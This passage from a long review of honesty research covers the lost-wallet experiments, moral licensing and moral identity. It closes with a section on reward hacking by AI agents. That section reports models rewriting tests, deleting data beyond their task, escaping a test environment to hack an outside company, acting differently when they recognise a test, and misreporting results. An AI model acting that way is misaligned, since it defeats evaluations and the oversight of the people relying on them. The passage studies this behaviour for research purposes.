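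The labels "voter" and "cheater" also differ in how strongly a single act counts as evidence for or against them. A woman who has voted for 20 years can miss an election and still think of herself as a voter. Lying for money is stronger evidence of being a cheater, because honest people rarely do it, while dishonest people often behave honestly. A noun that draws attention to what an act implies about a person should therefore have more influence when the act is a lie.

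However, one of the researchers was quoted in National Geographic's *The power of nouns* in 2011 as saying that a noun probably had to name an identity people want. The team had begun trying to discourage waste with the label "energy hog", but had not yet got it to work. If failed attempts like this go unpublished, the published experiments will make unwelcome labels look more effective than they are.

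The voting results also remove much of the outside support for the cheating result. Bryan's early experiments on voting and cheating both had ingenious designs, few participants and large effects. When other teams used far more people, the voting effect fell from at least 11 points to roughly zero, and the cheating effect in Japan was less than a third as large as in the experiment being repeated. The voting experiments are one more reason to expect the true effect on cheating to be near the bottom of the plausible range from Japan.

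## Lost wallets and the cost of feeling like a thief

The amount of money at stake, like the choice of a noun, can change what an act implies about a person. Someone who fails to return a lost wallet containing only business cards can put it down to laziness, but if the wallet also holds cash, doing nothing starts to look like theft. More cash makes the wallet more tempting to keep, but it may also make it harder for people to keep it and still see themselves as honest.

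### How the wallets were lost

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent business card case holding a key, a grocery list in the local language, and three business cards with a man's name and email address. Some wallets, chosen at random, also held the equivalent of US$13.45 in cash, adjusted for local purchasing power.

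The assistant took the wallet to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, cultural establishment or public office such as a police station. He told an employee that he had found it around the corner and was in a hurry, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving his name. Each wallet had its own email address, and the researchers counted a wallet as reported if somebody wrote to its address within 100 days. They didn't learn what happened to the other wallets.

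Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and no country had a statistically significant drop. Rates varied widely between countries. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *People Are Surprisingly Honest About Returning Lost Wallets*, money raised the rate from 74 to 79 percent in Switzerland and from 7 to 22 percent in China.

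To test whether $13.45 was too little to tempt anyone, the researchers also handed in wallets holding $94.15 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland. Employees reported 72 percent of them. That rate should be compared with the rates for other wallets in the same three countries, where reporting was already above the worldwide average. The table shows those rates, along with the forecasts that 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists made for the United States.

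| | No money | $13.45 | $94.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallets reported (US, UK and Poland) | 46% | 61% | 72% |
| Public's average forecast (US) | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| Economists' average forecast (US) | 69% | 69% | 66% |

Only 18 percent of the public and 29 percent of the economists correctly predicted that people would report lost wallets more often when the wallets held more money. Members of the public could earn a bonus for accuracy. When the researchers questioned them further, they expected self-interest to grow and concern for the owner to fade as the sum increased, and they gave little weight to the discomfort of feeling like a thief.

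### A model with four motives

Cohn and colleagues explain the results with a model in which four things matter to the person holding the wallet: the money she could keep, the effort of contacting the owner, her concern for the owner, and the cost of coming to see herself as a thief, which they call theft aversion. In a simplified form, she reports the wallet if

*a* × (*m* + *k*) + *S*(*m*) > *m* + *e*

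Here *m* is the cash, *k* is what the other contents are worth to the owner, and *e* is the effort of writing an email. The weight *a* is how much she values a dollar in the owner's pocket compared with a dollar in her own, and *S*(*m*) is the cost of feeling like a thief.

Most people care less about a stranger's money than about their own, so *a* is below 1. Extra cash therefore adds more to the temptation to keep the wallet than to the finder's concern for the owner, and she becomes more likely to report it only if *S*, the cost of feeling like a thief, rises by more than the difference. If *a* is 0.2, adding $13.45 to an empty wallet makes her more likely to report it only if *S* rises by more than $10.76.

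The key helps separate the motives because it is valuable to the owner but useless to anyone else. In the same three countries, the researchers handed in some wallets with $13.45 but no key. Employees were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report these than wallets with the same money and a key. Removing the key doesn't change the temptation or, presumably, the feeling of being a thief, so the difference should reflect concern for the owner.

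To measure theft aversion, the researchers surveyed representative samples in the three countries. They asked respondents to imagine receiving one of the wallets and to rate from 0 to 10 how much failing to return it would feel like stealing. The ratings were higher for $13.45 than for no money, and higher still for $94.15. Including a key made no reliable difference. The model requires this pattern, because *S* should depend on what the finder could use and not on what is valuable only to the owner.

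### Other reasons to report a full wallet

The researchers did not manipulate self-image in the field. They interpreted the employees' behavior using a survey in which other people imagined the same situation. A respondent who calls keeping $94 "stealing" may mean that she would feel like a thief, that it is illegal, or that her colleagues would think badly of her. A field test of self-image could have put a mirror behind some of the counters or changed what the research assistant said.

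The researchers did check several rival explanations:

- **Punishment.** If employees feared getting caught, cash should have made more difference where there were security cameras, where other people were present, or in US states with stricter lost-property laws. None of these explained much.
- **Taking the cash and returning the rest.** The researchers collected some of the reported wallets and found more than 98 percent of the money still inside.
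- **A reward.** People in the surveys didn't expect a larger reward for returning a wallet with more money.

The first check is useful but not conclusive, because the researchers didn't assign cameras or bystanders at random. A hotel with cameras probably differs in other ways from one without them. The man who handed over the wallet also knew what was in it and where the employee worked. An owner is more likely to come looking for $94 than for a grocery list, and the employee may have wanted an email as proof of having tried to return the wallet. A visible observer reduces lying about die rolls more than seeing one's own face does, so reputation could easily matter here too.

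Workplace rules might also explain the effect. Some employers presumably tell staff to record valuables and find the owner, and an employee might apply such a rule to cash but not to a few business cards. The effect held across different kinds of institution, so special procedures at banks or police stations can't account for all of it. But as Scientific American points out, the experiment can't show what passers-by do with a wallet they find on the street.

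The model also has a weakness that these checks don't address, because it assumes that the employee sees the cash as something to gain. Consider a receptionist who would never dream of taking it. She is choosing between writing an email and leaving the wallet in a drawer, so the temptation and the threat to her self-image both drop out, and she writes if

*a* × (*m* + *k*) > *e*

For her, concern for the owner is enough to explain why money increases reporting. Suppose *a*, the weight she gives the owner's loss, is 0.2, the key is worth $5 to the owner, and writing an email is a $2 nuisance. Her concern comes to $1 for the wallet without money, so she ignores it, and to $3.69 for the one that also holds $13.45, so she reports it. Adding the key raised reporting by 9.2 points, which shows that such concern matters, and adding $13.45 in cash raised it by 15 points. Nobody measured what employees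 thought the key was worth to its owner, so we can't tell from these two figures how much of the cash effect is due to theft aversion.

A cleaner test would replace the cash with a voucher of the same value that only the owner could use. If employees reported those wallets as often as the ones with cash, concern for the owner would be the better explanation. A lower reporting rate would support theft aversion.

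### What happened to the other wallets in China

How plausible the honest receptionist is depends on what employees do with the wallets they never email about. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, tried to find out in China, which had the lowest reporting rate in the original experiment. They handed in 496 wallets in ten cities and later went back to collect them. Yan (2023) reports in *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty*, published in the state-owned China Daily, that the observers used hidden cameras and that the project began after team members sensed that Chinese people felt insulted by the original ranking.

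The results by group come from *China Derangement Syndrome*, a blog essay that defends China's reputation:

| | No money | With money |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody emailed the owner | 22.2% | 32.7% |
| The team got the wallet back | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| The team got it back with nothing missing | 75.0% | 65.7% |

The first row shows a replication of the original effect. Assuming the groups were of equal size, cash raised the emailing rate by between 3 and 18 percentage points. Cash made no clear difference to whether the team got the wallet back.

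Overall, 27.4 percent of the wallets led to an email, and the team recovered 77.8 percent. Even if that included every wallet that led to an email, the team also recovered at least two-thirds of the others. Most employees who didn't write had therefore apparently not stolen the wallet. But it is harder to keep a wallet when somebody comes to collect it, so some employees may have handed over one they would otherwise have kept.

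Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn (2023), in *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”*, argue that emailing is still the better sign of honesty. Among recovered wallets that had held cash, 13 percent of those without an email and 5 percent of those with one were missing some of the money. Chance could just barely explain this gap. Even if the gap is real, 87 percent of those without an email still had all their money.

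Employees' own views also matter, since failing to contact the owner can damage their honest self-image only if it seems dishonest to them. After the team revealed that this was a study, only 39 percent of the employees who answered said that failing to contact the owner was dishonest, compared with 62 percent of people in a national survey. Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn rightly distrust the 39 percent figure. Between 25 and 30 percent of employees didn't answer, and those who did knew what the researchers were studying. Employees who hadn't contacted the owner also had an obvious reason to say that this wasn't dishonest. But they were less likely to answer, which could have made the figure too high.

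### The argument over missing cash and collectivism

The measure in the bottom row of the table is biased against wallets with money, because nobody can take money from a wallet that has none. This could explain why wallets with money were less likely to come back complete, which seems to contradict the original finding. Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn simulated 10,000 experiments in which employees in both groups were equally inclined to take cash. The money group looked worse in 96 percent of them and significantly different in 41 percent, whereas a fair measure would have given about 50 and 5 percent. When they left out the money and counted only the other items, about 72 percent of wallets with money and 75 percent of those without came back complete, a difference that chance could explain.

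Zhang, Sun and four colleagues defended the Chinese study in *Reply to Tannenbaum et al.* (2023). According to *China Derangement Syndrome*, they objected that about a quarter of the simulated cases were impossible, such as a wallet without money that had lost money. This doesn't weaken the criticism much, because those cases represented people who would have taken cash if there had been any. The simulation then treated the theft as unobservable, as it was in the real experiment. A retrieval study that compared wallets containing $13.45 with wallets containing $94.15 would avoid the problem, because both groups would have money to steal.

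Yang and colleagues also proposed that people in collectivist cultures are more inclined to keep a wallet safe than to contact its owner. As evidence, they reported that wallet recovery was higher in more collectivist provinces, using the share of farmland devoted to rice as one measure of collectivism. But their analysis also adjusted for each city separately, and once a statistical model accounts for which city a wallet was in, the province's collectivism can't add any information. Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn showed that changing the baseline city could turn the supposed effect from clearly positive to clearly negative. When they ran 4,400 versions of the analysis without the city adjustments, collectivism was not significant in any of them.

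The Chinese team replied that its measure was for provinces, not cities, and that its sample was small. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *"A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS"*, sided with the critics on the first point, since including the city in the model also accounts for the province. On the second, he thought a small study with inconclusive results shouldn't have claimed to "reveal" anything about culture. So collectivism remains an unproven explanation, but the recovery figures don't depend on it. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe* lists the Chinese study as the only replication of the wallet experiment, with a mixed outcome.

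### A wallet that is easier to return

Many people in China rarely use email, which may also explain why few of them emailed. For *Randomized studies in China show that … promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (2025), Hung, Yiu and colleagues left 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing with a code that opened a contact page in WeChat, the country's main messaging app. On average, employees reported 59.3 percent of them, although none held any money. In the original experiment, the rate for wallets without money in China was 7 percent. The two experiments differed in several other ways, including the cities and some of the messages on the wallets, and Hung and colleagues warn against a direct comparison. Still, the gap makes it risky to treat the original ranking of countries as a ranking of honesty.

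The original researchers had seen that customs could distort the measure. They planned to include Japan, but in a pilot people took the wallets to nearby police booths instead of contacting the owner. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2022) later reported that countries' reporting rates account for some of the differences in economic development and government effectiveness that existing measures miss. That suggests the rates measure something real, though people in richer countries may also report more wallets because they are more used to email at work.

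The researchers assigned the cash at random within each country, so email habits can't explain why it increased reporting, but suspicion might. Hung and colleagues asked 1,052 people in eight Chinese cities to imagine receiving a wallet, and those who imagined one without money were more likely to suspect a scam than those who imagined one with a large sum. People in online discussions had described a trick in which the owner accuses the finder of stealing cash that was never there. An employee who receives an empty wallet from a stranger in a hurry therefore has some reason not to contact the owner.

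The same survey also supports the original model. Money made participants more worried about being a thief, the key made them more concerned for the owner, and both feelings were associated with a greater intention to report the wallet. But a large sum also gave them a stronger sense of civic duty. These feelings tend to occur together, and the participants were only imagining the wallet, so we can't tell from their answers which feeling would make someone act.

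### Why stakes matter more here than in the laboratory

Larger sums made people more honest about wallets, although higher pay had little effect on cheating in the matrix task and in private die rolls. This could be because money changes what kind of act it is. Misreporting a die roll is a lie whether it earns one franc or three, but failing to report a wallet is mere neglect when it holds a grocery list and closer to theft when it holds a lot of cash. In the terms of self-concept maintenance, the money makes the act harder to excuse, so the threshold for acceptable dishonesty falls as the temptation grows. Mazar and colleagues' theory allows for this but doesn't predict it, and Cohn and colleagues note that it was unclear beforehand how self-image would affect honesty as the sum grew.

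The other possible reason is effort. Suppose that the cost of feeling like a thief is simply proportional to the money, so that *S*(*m*) = *s* × *m*. Reporting a die roll truthfully takes no more effort than lying, and there is no key to return. A person is then honest whenever *a* + *s* is greater than 1, whatever the stakes, because *m* appears on both sides and cancels out. With a wallet, she has to make an effort to be honest, and she reports it if

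(*a* + *s* − 1) × *m* > *e* − *a* × *k*

A woman for whom *a* is 0.2 and *s* is 1 never lies about a die roll, but with the same $5 key and $2 nuisance as before, she reports a wallet only if it holds more than $5. She can therefore ignore the stakes in the laboratory and respond to them at the counter, even though what the act means to her hasn't changed.

These explanations make different predictions about a wallet that takes no effort to return. If cash matters because it makes failing to return the wallet feel like theft, it should still increase reporting. But if it matters because it makes the effort worthwhile, the increase should disappear, or even reverse as the money tempts less scrupulous people. Hung and colleagues' WeChat wallets would have been a good test if some of them had contained money.

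Restaurant experiments come closer to it, because giving back extra change takes only a few words. For *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?* (2013), Ofer Azar, Shira Yosef and Michael Bar-Eli arranged for cash-paying customers in Israel to get either 10 or 40 shekels too much change (about $3 or $12). Diners kept the money at 128 of 192 tables of one or two people, but they were more likely to return the larger amount. Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek (2021) found the same in a registered replication with 219 customers in the Czech Republic.

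That is hard to explain by effort, but it fits the idea that keeping a larger sum feels more like stealing. It also fits concern for the waiter, who might have to make up the loss. Some customers who kept 10 shekels may never have noticed the mistake, and others could at least tell themselves that they hadn't. Regular customers in Israel returned the money much more often than one-time customers, which suggests that they also cared what the waiter would think of them.

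## What happens to an honest self-image after good and bad deeds

Most of the experiments described so far recorded a single decision, such as whether to return a wallet or keep extra change. Outside experiments, people face many such decisions, and each one may affect how they see themselves when they make the next. Suppose a student honestly reports a poor score on Monday. On Tuesday she may be honest again, because she now thinks of herself as someone who tells the truth. Or she may feel that she has proved her honesty and can add a grid or two to her score. Psychologists call the first pattern moral consistency and the second moral licensing.

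Bad deeds may also affect later behavior in either direction. Someone who has cheated may cheat again because she has stopped expecting better of herself, or she may take extra care to be honest next time to make up for it.

### Where the two theories came from

Consistency is the older idea. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported that people who agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one later, now known as the foot-in-the-door effect. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a moral version, in which people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were then more likely to sign up to give blood. Helping once may lead people to see themselves as helpful, as in the theory of self-signalling.

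Benoît Monin and Dale Miller brought licensing to prominence in 2001. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023) summarises one of their experiments. Some participants first had the chance to pick a Black woman for an imaginary job, and those who did were more willing to prefer a White man for a second job than participants who had not had that chance. In *Striving for the Moral Self* (2011), Jennifer Jordan, Elizabeth Mullen and Keith Murnighan extended the idea to cheating. People who recalled doing something immoral cheated less afterwards than people who recalled doing something moral.

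Researchers explain licensing in two ways. Good deeds may work like deposits in a bank account, which a later misdeed draws on. Or they may work like credentials, which change what the later act seems to mean. For example, a man who has just recommended a Black woman can tell himself that his preference for a White man has nothing to do with prejudice. If credentials work as excuses, they should help most when an act is open to interpretation. Brown, Tamborski and colleagues (2011), in *Moral Credentialing and the Rationalization of Misconduct*, found that participants who had established their good character by answering moral dilemmas cheated more on a maths task, but only when the cheating was easy to rationalise.

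### Licensing in larger studies

Writing about one's own moral traits has had different effects in different studies. Ferguson and colleagues cite one team whose participants gave less to charity afterward, another whose participants behaved more generously, and a third that found no effect. A well-known finding that people cheat more after choosing environmentally friendly products failed to replicate. Monin and Miller's basic effect did replicate in a large multi-laboratory project, but the effect size (Cohen's *d*) fell from 0.87 to 0.15.

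Pooling the studies hasn't settled how strong moral licensing is. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put the average effect at 0.31 and found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* corrected for this difference with two methods, one of which reduced the average to 0.18 and the other to slightly below zero.

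In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by drawing studies at random from the literature and repeating them online with two and a half times as many participants. They registered every analysis in advance.

| Result | Original findings | Replications (25 findings) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

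The 8 percent comes from two findings, one of them only marginally significant. If there were no real effects, 25 tests would still produce at least one significant licensing result about half the time, but they would almost never produce five significant consistency results, so some of those five are probably real. However, all five concerned charity or the environment, while both licensing results concerned bad behaviour. In the clearer licensing result, people who had earned money on a platform with a social purpose declared less of it for tax.

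Ferguson and colleagues found a similar split in their meta-analysis. Good deeds reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour afterwards, where the average effect was 0.25, and to consistency only in foot-in-the-door studies, where it was 0.44. So licensing may be more relevant to cheating than its overall record suggests, although publication bias could have inflated the 0.25 estimate.

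Whether anyone is watching may matter more. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was about 0.51 when somebody observed the participants and roughly zero when nobody did. The estimate for observed participants comes from only 11 results and 546 people, and its plausible range extends down to zero. The experiments also differed in many other ways. Still, the contrast suggests that people allow themselves to behave worse mainly after they have proved themselves to others. Nobody watches a private die roll, so licensing should have little effect on cheating there.

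### Making up for a bad deed

People seem to make amends after bad deeds. Ferguson and colleagues found that people who had done or recalled something bad tended to do more good afterwards (an effect size of 0.27), and found no reliable sign that one bad deed leads to another.

*The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior* (Keller and Szakál, 2025) tested this with cheating and also measured self-image, which few studies do. The researchers randomly assigned most of 2,194 Hungarian students to answer four questions about their own everyday dishonesty, such as cheating for better grades. All the students then rated their own honesty from 0 to 10 and reported ten rolls of a virtual die. Higher reported totals improved their chances of getting a voucher worth about $10.

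| | No reminder | Reminder of past dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of own honesty | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Total of ten rolls (35 if honest) | 37.1 | 36.4 |

The reminder removed about a third of the over-reporting, though the true reduction could be from almost nothing to about 70 percent. The drop in self-rated honesty is much more certain. Mazar and colleagues could easily have missed a drop of this size in their experiment with 44 students.

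Keller and Szakál conclude that thinking less of themselves *caused* the students to cheat less. Their statistical method supports this only if the four questions affected cheating solely by lowering self-image. But questions about cheating for grades also remind students of morality, which could have made them more honest without changing their opinion of themselves. An experiment that changed self-image without mentioning cheating would separate the effect of self-image from the effect of the reminder.

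### Does cheating escalate?

If people made up for every lapse, their cheating would stay within limits, but a common worry is that each small offence makes the next one easier. The best-known support for this is *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), by Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot, in which people's self-serving lies to a partner grew over repeated rounds. Ariely's part in the insurance study doesn't discredit this experiment, but results from other teams are safer to rely on.

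Repeated reporting went with higher claims in Zurich but slightly lower ones in Abeler and colleagues' pooled studies. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026), people played 20 rounds with a simulated partner they believed was real. The partner reported a roll first, and the participant could win money only by reporting the same number. Honest players would match about 3.3 times in the 20 rounds. Matches were no more common in the last ten rounds than in the first ten, even when the partner was obviously claiming too many high numbers.

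Some groups in that experiment hardly cheated, so there was little cheating to escalate. But participants clearly cheated when a win also triggered a donation to a charity of their choice, and their cheating didn't grow either. In the researchers' model, the average when the partner was dishonest was about 5.7 matches with the donation and 4.3 without it. The donation cost participants nothing, so it gave them a good deed and an excuse to cheat at the same time.

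Escalation may depend on how much a person cares about being moral. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* reports an experiment that varied about 145 people's earlier behaviour and the moral arguments they had to write, then gave them a chance to keep money. Earlier behaviour had no reliable effect by itself and mattered only in combination with the arguments and how important morality was to the person. Rationalising contributed more to escalation among people who cared less about being moral. A three-way interaction is easy to find by chance in so few people, so the result needs replicating.

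### Forgetting the rules

People might also protect their self-image by forgetting. In *Sweeping Dishonesty under the Rug*, Shu and Gino (2012) had 109 students read an honour code and driving-licence rules before the matrix task. They reported that students who cheated remembered less of the honour code afterwards than those who didn't, but just as much of the licence rules. In another experiment, this gap appeared only after people had had the chance to cheat, which is evidence against the idea that cheaters read the code less carefully.

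Harvard's findings of misconduct, which Gino denies, concerned other studies, but these results still need independent support. The closest independent test is less favourable. In *Unethical amnesia responds more to instrumental than to hedonic motives*, Fabio Galeotti, Charlotte Saucet and Marie Claire Villeval (2020) asked more than 1,300 people to recall their behaviour in a game that allowed cheating. Wanting to feel good about themselves was not enough to make people forget, but they were more likely to forget when it could help them justify keeping undeserved money. The researchers studied memory of the act, not of the rules, but their result suggests that people forget more to excuse what they are about to do than to feel better about what they have done.

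### How well does a moral identity predict behaviour?

Experiments on past deeds try to change people's self-image for a few minutes. Karl Aquino and Americus Reed instead measured a lasting difference between people. Their 2002 questionnaire lists nine traits, including honest, fair and kind, and people rate how much they agree with statements about having them. The internalization scale measures how much the traits matter to a person privately, and the symbolization scale measures how much the person shows them to others. According to *How relevant for you is to be a moral person?*, only internalization predicted whether people actually donated in the original studies.

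Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, pooled 111 studies that used this questionnaire or similar measures. The average correlation between moral identity and moral behaviour was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Moral identity therefore accounted for about 5 percent (0.22 squared) of the differences in behaviour between people. If we split people into two halves by moral identity, about 57 percent of the stronger half would behave better than the typical person, compared with 43 percent of the weaker half.

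Part of the 0.22 correlation may come from people describing both their character and their conduct favourably. Crone and Levy (2018), in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, avoided this by having 711 Americans roll a die in private and report the result online for money. People with higher internalization scores tended to report lower rolls (r = −0.16), but symbolization had no clear relationship with the rolls people reported.

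Luck weakens the measured connection, because an honest person can roll a 6. Suppose a quarter of people always claim a 6 and everyone else is honest. Being a liar would then correlate with the number reported at only 0.59, so a correlation of 0.16 with reports would imply a correlation of about 0.27 with being a liar. That would account for only 7 percent of the variation in who lies. The rest could come from how much people need the money, whether they have an excuse, what they think others do, and other factors.

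A correlation also doesn't show that strengthening someone's moral identity would make her more honest. In the few studies that tried to bring moral identity to mind, or measured it indirectly, Hertz and Krettenauer found an average correlation of only 0.11. This is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.22, the same as the effect of the noun wording in Japan.

### Expecting to be tempted

People who care about honesty may still fail to notice that a small lie conflicts with it. Oliver Sheldon and Ayelet Fishbach treated this as a problem of self-control in *Anticipating and Resisting the Temptation to Behave Unethically* (2015). One lie hardly seems to threaten a person's honesty, just as one biscuit hardly seems to threaten a diet. Sheldon and Fishbach proposed that people resist temptation if they see it coming and recognize that giving in would conflict with who they want to be.

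In one experiment, students flipped a coin to decide whether they had to proofread short or long passages. Those who had first written about temptation reported their flips honestly only if they also felt closely connected to their future selves. In other experiments, expecting temptation helped when people considered several workplace dilemmas together instead of one at a time. This makes sense if people judge each act against a threshold, because taking one pen is easy to excuse, but six such acts start to look like a habit.

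Writing about temptation may also remind people of their past misdeeds, as in the Hungarian experiment. That alone wouldn't explain why the effect of the exercise depended on how people thought about the future. But such combined effects take large samples to establish, and these are worth replicating.

### When a good self-image restrains people and when it excuses them

*Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016) concludes that people tend to stay consistent when they think about the values behind a good deed, and to relax their standards when they think concretely about what they accomplished. But Ferguson and colleagues found that existing theories don't readily explain their results.

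Self-signalling offers a possible reason why both patterns exist. Take the invented numbers used earlier for the noun wording, and suppose that 30 percent of honest people and 90 percent of dishonest people would tell a certain lie. How much a woman's opinion of herself suffers from telling it depends on how sure she was to begin with:

| How sure she is that she is honest | After telling the lie | Loss |
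|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 2 points |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| 10% | 4% | 6 points |

A woman who is almost certain of her honesty can lie with little damage to her self-image, which looks like licensing. If a reminder of past lies lowers her confidence from 90 to 75 percent, the next lie does more damage, so she has a stronger reason to be honest, as the Hungarian students apparently did. If she has nearly stopped thinking of herself as honest, she has little self-image left to protect and could cheat more and more. The same applies to an observer's opinion of her, which may be why licensing shows up mainly when people have an audience.

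The table describes how *sure* people are that they are honest, whereas Aquino and Reed's internalization scale measures how much they *care* about being honest. The more people care, the more it hurts to lose any confidence in their honesty, so caring should restrain them however confident they are. The modest negative correlation between internalization and cheating fits this. People who are confident but care little are more likely to use their confidence as an excuse, especially if the act is ambiguous or benefits a good cause. Praising people for their honesty could therefore backfire if it makes them surer that they are honest without making them care more.

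## How labels and instructions affect reward hacking in language models

Researchers can test language models for cheating much as they test students with a matrix sheet. They give the model a task scored by an automatic test, and leave open a way to pass the test without doing the task. They can also read what the model did at each step, so they don't have to estimate cheating from a group average.

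### How often current models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 20 models working as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that each model attempts every variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted 9,100 MB of data that another team was still using.

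The table shows some of the results from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report about the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
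| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 percent of the time on HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark, and Fable 5.2 about 10 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks with strict limits on what they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. On one task, which was impossible because of a set-up mistake, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation system.

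In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation to test whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports rates of 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and zero for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a test with no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

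Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so nobody outside the company can correct the results for it.

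### Telling a model not to cheat

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the simplest remedy, asking a model not to cheat, often didn't work. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that rewrote the tests or the scoring code, or found an existing solution and used it.

It can be hard to say whether a shortcut counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests of ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated on 76 percent of one set of realistic multi-file tasks, but on only about 3 percent of a set of short puzzles. Stronger models generally cheated more, but AISI found no such trend in its newer tests and thinks that a model's training matters more than its ability.

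The largest test of instructions comes from the security company Dreadnode. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. The first didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The strictest listed the forbidden acts and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs under the first prompt and 8.5 percent under the strictest.

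That is a reduction of about three-quarters, far more than any reminder has achieved in a large study of people. But the strictest prompt contained a threat and a detailed rule, so we can't infer much about moral reminders from the drop. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the software that ran the test. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating.

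Four models cheated more with an instruction than without one, but this may be due to chance. Each model tried each task only once per prompt, and a rise from one cheating run in 23 to three could easily be luck.

Anthropic has run similar comparisons on impossible tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is the company's safety report on that model, and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, gives these rates:

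| | No warning | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Programming: Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer screen: Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Using a computer screen: Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Opus 4.6 hacked more on the screen tasks after the warning. The percentages are consistent with groups of 75 to 80 runs, and chance could easily produce the increase in groups of that size.

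An instruction may work by making the rules clear to the model. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the task. A clear rule should help with that. But ignorance of the rules can't explain all of the cheating, because AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead. *CS2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models on 24 versions of a sorting task. Agents often hacked an impossible version despite an explicit ban, and often acknowledged that they were taking a dishonest route.

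A sentence that contains no rule can also have a large effect on cheating. In one environment that tempts models to cheat, peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57 and 53 percent). The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task with a flawed scoring system, and sometimes misreported the numbers its code used.

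The instructions in Kouremetis's study name acts and penalties but don't tell the model what kind of agent it is. They therefore can't show whether "don't be a cheater" works better than "don't cheat", or whether it helps to call a model an honest engineer. To test this, researchers would run the same model on the same tasks with two prompts that differ only in whether they use the noun. If the model cheated in 20 percent of runs with one prompt and 15 percent with the other, about 900 runs of each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many people would be expensive, but it is a modest number of runs for a language model.

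The private die roll is also an awkward test for a language model. Köbis and colleagues had models report die rolls on other people's instructions, so the results measured the models' willingness to obey rather than their temptation to cheat.

### From hacking to other misbehaviour

Several experiments suggest that models that learn to reward hack often behave abnormally in other situations too, which makes reward hacking a bigger problem.

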